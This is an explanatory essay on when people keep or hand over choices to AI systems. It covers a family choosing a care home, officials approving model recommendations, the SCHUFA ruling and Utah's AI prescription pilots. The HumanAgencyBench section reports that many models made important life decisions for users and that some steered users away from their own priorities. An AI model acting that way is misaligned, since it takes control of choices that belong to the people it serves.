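A family can write its own criteria, merge them with a chatbot's and still hand over the decision later without noticing. If it then asks the chatbot to weight the criteria and score the options, the family only has to add up the results. The family would still sign the contract with the home, so it could truthfully say that people made the choice.

In advisory use, a model offers proposals or information, and a person makes the decision and can reject the proposals. In delegation, the model's output becomes the decision unless someone intervenes. "A human decides" can describe either arrangement, so it helps to check who does each part of the work.

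### Four functions and five arrangements

Engineers used to rate a whole automated system on one ten-step scale, from a person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

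A single scale suggests that more automation always means less human control. Separate ratings allow for a family that has a model fetch every inspection report but makes the choice entirely by itself. Here is how five arrangements for the care-home decision differ:

| Arrangement | Gathering information | Analyzing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lists criteria | Model suggests what to find out | Family | Family | Family |
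| It lists and weights them | Model suggests what to find out | Family scores the homes | Model sets how much each difference counts | Family |
| It scores the homes | Family and model | Model | Family sets the weights | Family |
| It recommends a home | Model | Model | Model proposes, family accepts or rejects | Family |
| It acts unless stopped | Model | Model | Model | Model, unless someone objects in time |

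In the last arrangement, a chatbot with access to the daughter's email might accept the room at Home B on Friday unless she objects by Thursday night. This arrangement is designed to delegate the choice. The other four can be advice or delegation, depending on what the family does with the output.

The family doesn't necessarily lose more control with each row. A recommendation to choose Home B is easy to notice and reject, but a proposed weight looks like a technical detail. In the earlier swing-weighting example, Home B wins only if contentment gets more than half the total weight. If the model proposes a weight of 0.45 for contentment and nobody questions it, Home A wins by 55 to 45, even though the family scored both homes itself.

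Criteria fit awkwardly into the four functions. People who automate a control room usually know what a good result is, so the scheme has no separate function for deciding what matters. The table puts a list of criteria under help with gathering information, but the list also limits which considerations can affect the choice later.

### Signs that a person still has the choice

Five signs help to show whether someone is taking advice or has handed over the decision:

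- They can add criteria and strike them out.
- They set the weights.
- They have the time and information to disagree.
- They sometimes do disagree.
- They answer for the result.

Advice is hard to tell from delegation when an official approves every recommendation. Suppose a model recommends which applicants should get priority for public housing, and an official has approved all of the last 200 recommendations. Perhaps the official isn't reading them, or perhaps they were all sound.

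The approval record can't settle this unless somebody knows how often the model is wrong. If a share *e* of its recommendations are wrong, and the official catches a share *d* of those, the chance of approving all 200 is (1 − *e* × *d*)²⁰⁰. For an official who catches half of the mistakes and never rejects a sound recommendation, the results are:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Chance of approving all 200 |
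|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

An unbroken run of approvals is strong evidence that the official isn't checking properly if 5% of the recommendations are wrong, but if only 0.1% are wrong, a careful official would usually produce the same run. The department could find out more by having the official decide a random sample of cases before seeing the recommendations, or by planting some faulty recommendations. Requiring a minimum number of rejections would be less useful, because an official could meet the target by rejecting cases at random.

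The official's working conditions also help distinguish advice from delegation. Someone who approves 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a file. If the screen shows only a score, the official has no grounds for disagreeing, even with more time.

An official may have no right to change the criteria or weights because the law or an elected council sets them. This isn't a sign of delegation to the model, since people still make that part of the choice. But if the supplier's model produced the criteria and nobody in government reviewed them, the department has given that part of the choice to the model, and the official's approval doesn't change that.

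Answering for the result is the weakest sign on its own, because an official who signs every decision can take the blame for mistakes they had no practical chance to prevent. Together, the five signs suggest that an official who sees only scores and approves 200 of them in a day has delegated the decision. An official who reads the files, and whose own verdicts on the sample match the model's, is taking advice, even if their approval record is identical.

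The same arrangement can also work differently for different people. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 810 volunteers judge whether statements about food were facts or myths, with the option of seeing ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. People who tend to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the verdict but spent less time on the explanation, while people who tend to gather information thoroughly spent more time on it. These are correlations from one kind of task, but they suggest that offering an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it to disagree. If one member of the family usually lets others decide, somebody else should probably check the chatbot's work.

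### Which AI people would consult, and which they would let act

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people want the same things from an AI that advises them and one that acts for them. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. For each one, they saw replies from three AI advisers and chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

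In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The replies below are for a participant who values caring for others more than achievement. The last column gives the results for all participants and dilemmas:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the person's values and favors the matching option | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
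| Favors the matching option for other reasons | Go to the party | Going shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Shares the person's values but favors the opposite option | Stay home and prepare | Caring also means keeping up the friendship without overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser used people's own values to argue for the opposite option, and its lead was statistically reliable. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative as well as confirm what they think.

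This result should be treated with caution. Random picks would have given each of the three advisers 33% of choices, and 60% still went to the two that recommended the option matching the person's values. The researchers also inferred that option from the questionnaire without asking people what they would do, so some participants may have preferred the opposite option all along and chosen the only adviser that agreed with them.

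If the family is leaning toward Home B, it could still use this idea by asking a chatbot for the strongest case for Home A, based only on what the family has said it cares about. That would give the family an argument to disagree with, and the family would still make the decision itself.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and this time they could refuse all three. The six tasks for consulting and acting included handling a conflict with someone close, dividing a charity donation and screening job applicants. People refused every adviser in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. They refused every adviser in 27% of choices about drafting replies to friends, which they could edit before sending, though these situations differed from the other six.

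The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because the tasks and people were the same in both. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see what the advisers would say or do. People also had no clear favorite among the advisers for any of these roles, so sharing someone's values wasn't enough to make an adviser the obvious choice to act for them.

People whose questionnaires showed a stronger preference for one value over its rival were more likely to refuse help with drafting. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. They were also more likely to refuse to consult an adviser, but the pattern for acting was unclear. If this holds more widely, people facing an unfamiliar decision may be among the most willing to accept an AI's help, because they don't yet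 have settled preferences.

### Whether assistants leave the decision to the user

People can also lose part of a choice when the assistant is too ready to make it for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors that could support people's control over their own lives, including leaving important decisions to the user.

The researchers used a model to write 500 requests for this test. In each, a simulated user asks the assistant to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. The user also argues that the assistant should decide, for example because the user is under stress. The researchers added these arguments because, in early trials without them, the assistants consistently left the decision to the user. Each reply started with ten points, and another model deducted points for faults.

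The average score was 39.2% of the available points. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models from the same company also differed greatly, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scoring 3.5%.

The typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Such a reply is advice to someone who will think it over, but the simulated users had promised to follow it, so the model would have made the decision for them.

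Another of the six tests is closer to choosing criteria. The simulated user has an unusual priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. The assistant scores well if it accepts the priority rather than steering the user toward the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models did worst on this test, with 25.1%, although they did best at leaving the final decision to the user. An assistant may therefore decline to choose between the two homes and still talk the family out of the criterion "keeps her own hours".

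Sturgeon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn against treating the scores as a ranking. The benchmark tests only single replies, and some users may reasonably want a recommendation. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and this kind of behavior can change quickly. The newest models in the study scored between 62% and 81% at asking clarifying questions, while the average was 24%. The family can't assume that their chatbot will leave decisions to them, so they should say in their request what they want to decide themselves.

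### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Each exception requires safeguards. For contracts and consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

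The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, made it harder for an organization to exploit the word "solely" by adding a person at the end of the process to approve the results.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders who received its scores made the decisions.

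The Court of Justice considered three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. The decision has to affect the person significantly. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so this condition was met too.

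The score itself therefore counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies.

The Court was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. The lender would have to explain a calculation it generally knew nothing about.

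This reasoning resembles the fourth sign of retained choice. The Court gave more weight to how rarely banks departed from a low score than to who formally made the decision. But it didn't specify how rare those departures must be for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 low scorers is clearly covered, but one that refuses 70 might not be. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a legal commentary, notes that the practical meaning of "draws strongly" is still an open question.

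The judgment also concerned a score that one company passed to another. The same reasoning seems to apply to an official who approves everything the department's own system recommends, but the Court did not decide that question.

Article 22 doesn't stop the family from following a chatbot's advice about its own choice. It could matter if a care home in the EU bought scores for its applicants and almost always turned away those with low ones. The mother might then be entitled to meaningful information about how the scoring worked, including from the company that calculated her score.

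### From approval to sampling in Utah

Some organizations move from advice to delegation deliberately and in stages. Utah, for example, has allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

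Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the app then assesses the acne and produces a treatment plan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out how the physicians' role changes:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
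| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets and get written approval from the state. The targets include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

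In all three stages, the AI gathers the information, analyzes it and selects a treatment. Only the fourth function, acting, changes. In stage 1, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In stage 2, a patient may have used the treatment for a week before a physician sees the case, so the review can correct a mistake but not prevent it. In stage 3, physicians never see most of the prescriptions, which makes this delegation under supervision.

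The agreement target has the same weakness as the housing official's approval record. In stage 1, the physicians review prescriptions that the AI has already written, so high agreement could mean that the prescriptions are good or that the physicians are going along with them. The test would be stronger if the physicians wrote their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's.

The samples are also small. If the AI and the physicians agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Even if none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the long-run rate of such events could still be about 6 per 1,000.

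Sampling is better at finding widespread faults than rare ones. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them contain the same mistake. A 10% sample has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them. Reviewing every side effect improves the odds, but only for mistakes that the patient notices and reports.

Utah used a similar approach in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

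Whoever takes over a decision has to take over responsibility for it. A doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for any harm it does. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello said it was unclear whether Doctronic would have the same responsibility, because the courts had not yet had to decide. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health addresses part of this problem by making the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service during the 12-month pilot and forbidding terms of service that disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. It also specifies that the state doesn't endorse the technology.

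Utah can stop at stage 1 if the first hundred prescriptions go badly. The family can't copy this gradual approach because they are making only one decision, where to place their mother.

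## When a person should keep the choice

The family could keep control of the criteria, the weights, the final selection, or some combination of these. A good reason to keep control of one may not apply to the others.

Whether a person should keep the choice also depends on the kind of decision. In one invented case, a warehouse owner is choosing roof insulation, and the only goal is to save as much money as possible over 20 years. In another, a council uses a model to rank applicants for public housing, and the applicants had no say in whether to use one.

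### Expertise and values

One argument for keeping the choice goes like this:

1. A choice depends on the facts about each option and on how much each difference between them matters.
2. An expert knows more of the facts.
3. Knowing the facts doesn't settle how much the differences should matter to the person choosing.

So the person choosing should make that judgment, even after taking expert advice on the facts.

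The third premise is disputable. Some questions of value are moral, such as how much of his income a son should spend on his mother's care. If these questions have right answers, some people may be better than others at finding them. *Moral Deference* argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He thinks there is something wrong with relying on it, even if its answers are true, but that this depends on what the user is deferring about:

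| Kind of deference | What the person takes from the adviser | Howell's view | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | A fact that bears on the moral question | Seems unproblematic | Whether agency staffing leads to falls |
| Derivative | A judgment about what the person's own values imply | Somewhat troubling, more so if the person doesn't know which values the adviser used | Weights that a model works out from the family's stated priorities |
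| Foundational | A value the person did not already hold | Most troubling | "Safety comes first", accepted because a chatbot wrote it |

Philosophers disagree about what a person loses by taking a moral answer from someone else. Hills (2013) holds in *Moral Testimony* that people should aim to understand why something is right, which includes being able to explain it and to work out the answer in a similar case. Being told the answer doesn't give them these abilities, though talking a problem through with an adviser can help develop them. Howell worries that a moral belief taken from someone else may not fit with a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. Hills replies that adopting the belief could still be a first step, and that the rest could come later.

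Neither view rules out all deference. Hills describes an example by the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a man, Peter, is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognizing it. Jones thinks he should sometimes take women's word that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Similarly, the family may care about dignity but not notice when carers talk about a resident as if she weren't there. They can reasonably take a nurse's word that this happens at Home A, because dignity is still their own value.

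Many of the values in this decision aren't moral, and some are preferences that only the mother can report. The argument therefore gives people a good reason to choose the criteria and weights themselves. It is a weaker reason for them to make the final selection, because once they have settled the weights and accepted the scores, only arithmetic remains.

### When nobody can know what an outcome will be like

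The mother may not know how much she would value life in a care home. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, raises this problem for people deciding whether to have a first child:

1. To choose rationally, they need at least a rough value for each outcome.
2. They usually try to get one by imagining what being a parent would be like for them.
3. They can't know this beforehand, because having a child is unlike anything they have experienced.
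4. A choice made on this basis is therefore not rational, whether or not they have the child.

Paul compares people who have never had a child to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she can't know what seeing red is like, or whether it will delight or frighten her. Having a child can also replace a person's core preferences with very different ones.

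If moving into a care home is similar, the weight the mother gives to contentment is partly a guess. That doesn't justify using a model's weight instead, because a model can't determine what the home would be like for her either. It can summarize how other residents responded, but she may differ from them. Her children have the same difficulty when they assure her she will love it once she settles in.

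*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences often resemble old ones closely enough for people to estimate how much they would like them. This reply works well for a care home, since the mother may have stayed in a hospital or shared a kitchen, and a two-week trial stay would tell her much more. Paul's argument applies only to choices based on what an outcome would be like to experience, so the family can still compare fees and falls in the usual way.

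In *Transformative Choices*, Chang doubts that experiences like these pose a special problem for standard theories of rational choice. She distinguishes them from cases in which the act of choosing changes who someone is. In those cases, people have a reason to make the final choice themselves. By deciding to leave her house, the mother might commit herself to a new life in a way she would not if her children told her where she was going.

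### Answering for the result

People harmed by a bad decision can reasonably ask for an explanation and a remedy. A model can write an explanation, but it can't pay compensation or be disciplined, so a person or an organization has to answer for the decision. Blaming someone for a decision they had no power to change would be unfair, so whoever answers for a decision should, it seems, also make it.

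But an organization can answer for a system without having anyone decide each case, as Nolla Health does under its agreement with Utah, much as a company guarantees its insulation. To do this responsibly, someone in the organization has to know what the system bases its decisions on and be able to change it, and someone has to be able to reverse a bad result. The need for an answerable person is therefore a reason for people to keep control of the criteria and weights and the power to overrule the system, but it doesn't require a person to make every selection.

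Hills's account of understanding suggests a test of whether someone is ready to answer for a choice. The daughter should be able to explain to her mother, in her own words, why they chose Home B, and say whether they would still choose it if half of its carers left. If she can only say that it had the highest score, the family needs to think more about the choice.

### Running one's own life

Another argument for keeping the choice is that people partly shape their own lives by choosing their homes, work and relationships. If someone else chooses for them, they lose some of this, even if the choice is a good one. So people should sometimes choose for themselves even when someone else would choose better.

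The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that deciding for oneself can matter in this way, but not that an independent person must decide everything. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, defends the view that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions in Raz's account:

- **Normal justification:** people would act more in line with the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by not following it.
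- **Independence:** in this matter, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.
- **Dependence:** the authority bases its instructions on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to those people.

Raz was writing about authorities that can impose duties, such as governments, and a chatbot can't impose any. But he also said that people who follow advice or technical devices remain self-reliant, because they use their own judgment when they decide to follow them.

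The warehouse owner's case could easily meet all three conditions. If a model picks better insulation than the owner would and works toward the owner's goal, the owner has little reason to insist on choosing. The mother, however, may have good reason to decide for herself where she lives and whom she eats with, even if she decides less well than the model would. A model that uses the priorities of an average resident would also fail the dependence condition, because it would not be weighing her reasons.

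### Catching mistakes and learning

A person who makes the final choice can catch some of a model's mistakes but may also reject good advice. Suppose a model chooses correctly between two options in 90 of 100 cases, and a person reviews its choices. If the person reverses half of the mistakes and 10% of the correct choices, they correct five cases and spoil nine, so the number of correct choices falls from 90 to 86. A person who corrects five mistakes improves the results only if they reverse fewer than five of the 90 correct choices.

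A reviewer therefore needs some ability to tell good choices from bad ones. The family may have that ability when a recommendation conflicts with something they know about their mother, but probably not when it depends on how a home manages medication.

Making decisions also gives people practice, which Hills considers necessary for developing moral understanding. The family may never choose another care home, so it has less to gain from practice than a housing official who will handle thousands of cases. But the family can still learn while making this decision, as it did when it realized during a visit how much the mother's evenings mattered.

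### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a way for people to use an AI's knowledge and still do the reasoning themselves. He compares two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that most AI decision aids work like Bluster and should work more like Prudence.

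His example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the features that support it, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and those that count against it, such as itchiness and an asymmetric shape. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images.

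Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists to support the approach. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. The family could do the same by telling a chatbot they think their mother would be happier in Home B, then asking for the evidence on both sides and what to check on a visit.

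The approach takes more effort. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, but the question was hypothetical. In an experiment he cites, the methods that made people think harder slightly reduced their reliance on bad recommendations, and people liked those methods least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also cautions that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

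Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The care home decision fits this description well. But he compares five kinds of decision aid, including his own, and finds that none helps determine what the people affected value. His proposal could help the family keep the final choice, but they would still have to work out for themselves how much weight to give each criterion.

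### Can a novice really choose?

Keeping the choice may mean little if people can't tell which criteria are sound. People new to a subject often can't, so they accept whatever criteria the model lists and approve the result those criteria lead to. On this view, they would do better to admit that they are relying on the model and make sure it is a good one.

Even choosing an adviser requires some judgment. Raz argued that people can reliably benefit from an authority only if they can know that it is legitimate. Kirby finds passages in Raz's work that point the other way, and Placani criticizes the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The requirement is still a sensible precaution for the family, since they can't count on picking a good adviser by luck.

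Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't check most of what they say, but can look for five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves:

| Evidence | How the family could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How well each expert answers the other's arguments | Show a chatbot's claim to a nurse, then show the chatbot the nurse's objection | A quick, polished answer may reflect only skill in debating |
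| Agreement from other experts | Ask other people who know care homes | They may all be repeating one source |
| Credentials and ratings from other experts | Check the nurse's qualifications | A good general reputation may not cover this question |
| Interests and biases | Find out who pays the adviser | A whole field can share a bias |
| Past record | Check earlier predictions that have since come true or failed | The family may have few predictions to check |

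Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research on cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A numerical example illustrates his point about agreement. Suppose an adviser would say "agency staffing raises the risk of falls" 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The adviser's statement then doubles the odds that the claim is true (0.8/0.4 = 2), so if the family started at 50%, it should now be about 67% confident. A second, equally reliable adviser who independently reaches the same view would double the odds again, raising the family's confidence to 80%. But if the second adviser is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the family should stay at 67%.

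Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation is still a useful warning about chatbots, which may have learned the same claim from the same web pages.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise, because novices can often check predictions they could not have made. For example, only a specialist can work out the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens that day. The family could ask a chatbot what they should expect to see at a home that relies heavily on agency staff, and then visit one. A few correct predictions would be modest evidence that the chatbot knows about staffing.

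Novices can make a real choice about whose facts to trust. *No Trespassing!* challenges the way Goldman frames the problem, but agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute by assessing the issue themselves. That is a good reason to take advice on which factual criteria matter. But the mother isn't a novice about her own life, so it doesn't justify letting the adviser decide how much her privacy is worth.

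### When the model would choose better

Suppose officials put the wrong applicant first in 80 of 1,000 housing decisions, while a model does so in 50. If the council insists that officials decide, 30 more people lose a home they should have had. The officials may value making the decisions, but it seems wrong to let applicants lose homes for that reason. *Moral Deference* supports the same conclusion, because the council should reduce its risk of wronging people.

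The best argument for delegating a decision that affects others is that people may be entitled to make their own mistakes, but not mistakes that harm other people. This also applies to children who insist on choosing for their mother when she or an adviser would choose better.

However, the figures depend on a standard for who should have come first. If the council ranks need by illness and the model ranks it by overcrowding, they can disagree without either having miscalculated. Somebody has to settle the criteria and weights before anyone can count mistakes. The argument can therefore justify delegating the final selection only after people have made those choices.

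### Whether checking is worth the time

Keeping a choice also takes time, which may cost more than the mistakes it prevents. As a rough guide, checking is worthwhile if:

chance of a mistake × chance of catching it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model picks the wrong insulation, a mistake would cost 2,000, and the warehouse owner would catch half of such mistakes by checking. Checking then saves 50 on average. If it takes three hours of the owner's time, worth 40 an hour, it costs 120, so the owner should skip the check.

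The family has much more to lose, since a bad choice could mean months of misery, while an extra visit takes only an afternoon. The council can save time by debating the criteria and weights once and applying them to thousands of applicants.

### How the arguments apply to the three cases

| Argument | Insulation | Care home | Public housing | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise doesn't settle values | Weak | Strong | Strong | Keeping criteria and weights |
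| Someone must answer | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Keeping criteria, weights and a power to overrule |
| Choosing is part of running one's life | Weak | Strong, for the mother | Weak for officials | The mother keeping all three parts |
| A person can catch mistakes and learn | Weak if the model has a good record | Moderate | Moderate | Keeping or checking the selection |
| A novice can't judge the criteria | Strong | Strong on facts, weak on values | Moderate | Taking advice on factual criteria |
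| The model may choose better | Strong | Weak until the mother sets her weights | Strong once the council sets the rules | Delegating the selection |
| Checking costs time | Strong | Weak | Strong for individual files | Delegating the selection |

When an owner is choosing insulation, their goal determines most of the weights. Suppose one product costs 12,000 and saves 1,500 a year, while another costs 8,000 and saves 1,200. Over 20 years, the more expensive one saves 18,000 after subtracting its price, and the cheaper one saves 16,000. The owner can leave the criteria, weights and selection to a model with a good record.

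Even an agreed goal can leave questions open, such as how to value future savings. The calculation counts a saving in year 20 as much as one today. If the owner has to borrow at 5% a year, the extra 4,000 for the more expensive product brings savings worth only about 3,740 today, so the cheaper product is the better choice. The owner should confirm the goal in enough detail to settle such questions, and mention anything else that matters, such as having to close the warehouse during the work.

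In the care home case, the arguments about values and running one's own life apply mostly to the mother, because she will live there. If her children choose the weights without her, she loses the decision much as they would if a chatbot chose the weights.

Whose weights are used could change the result. Leaving cost aside, the children might give safety 60% of the weight because they dread a phone call about a fall. Home A would then win by 64 to 62. Their mother might give safety only 40% because she would accept more risk to keep her evenings, and Home B would then win by 68 to 56. The children may be right about how likely she is to fall, and they should tell her, but the weight she gives that risk is up to her.

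The children have a say about the burdens they will carry. The son can decide how much he is willing to pay, and the daughter can decide how far she is willing to travel. Their mother can decide what the visits are worth to her, but not how many extra shifts her son should work. If her savings cover the fees, the cost is mainly her concern too.

She should therefore have the final say among the homes the family can afford, with a model supplying criteria to consider and evidence to check. If she were unable to decide, her children would have to choose for her. They should start from what she is known to care about, including her late suppers, rather than from their own preferences or those of a typical resident.

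**The public decision.** The applicants didn't choose the model, so the council can't justify using it by saying the applicants decided to trust it. Better results may not be enough either. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound decisions can't fully explain a democracy's authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also concludes that Raz's test of whether people do better by following an authority is inadequate for judging whether a democratic authority is legitimate.

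Elected councillors should therefore set the criteria and weights in public, after hearing from applicants. They may ask a model what other councils consider, but they should decide themselves how much weight to give a year on the waiting list compared with a damp bedroom. The model could then rank the applicants, if it does so more accurately than officials and the law allows it. Applicants need to be able to see why they were ranked where they were and appeal to someone with the power to change it.

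Officials should also keep reading a sample of complete files. A ranking can follow the council's rules and still miss hardship that the rules don't mention, such as a front door too narrow for a child's wheelchair. Someone has to notice such a case before the council can add the missing criterion.
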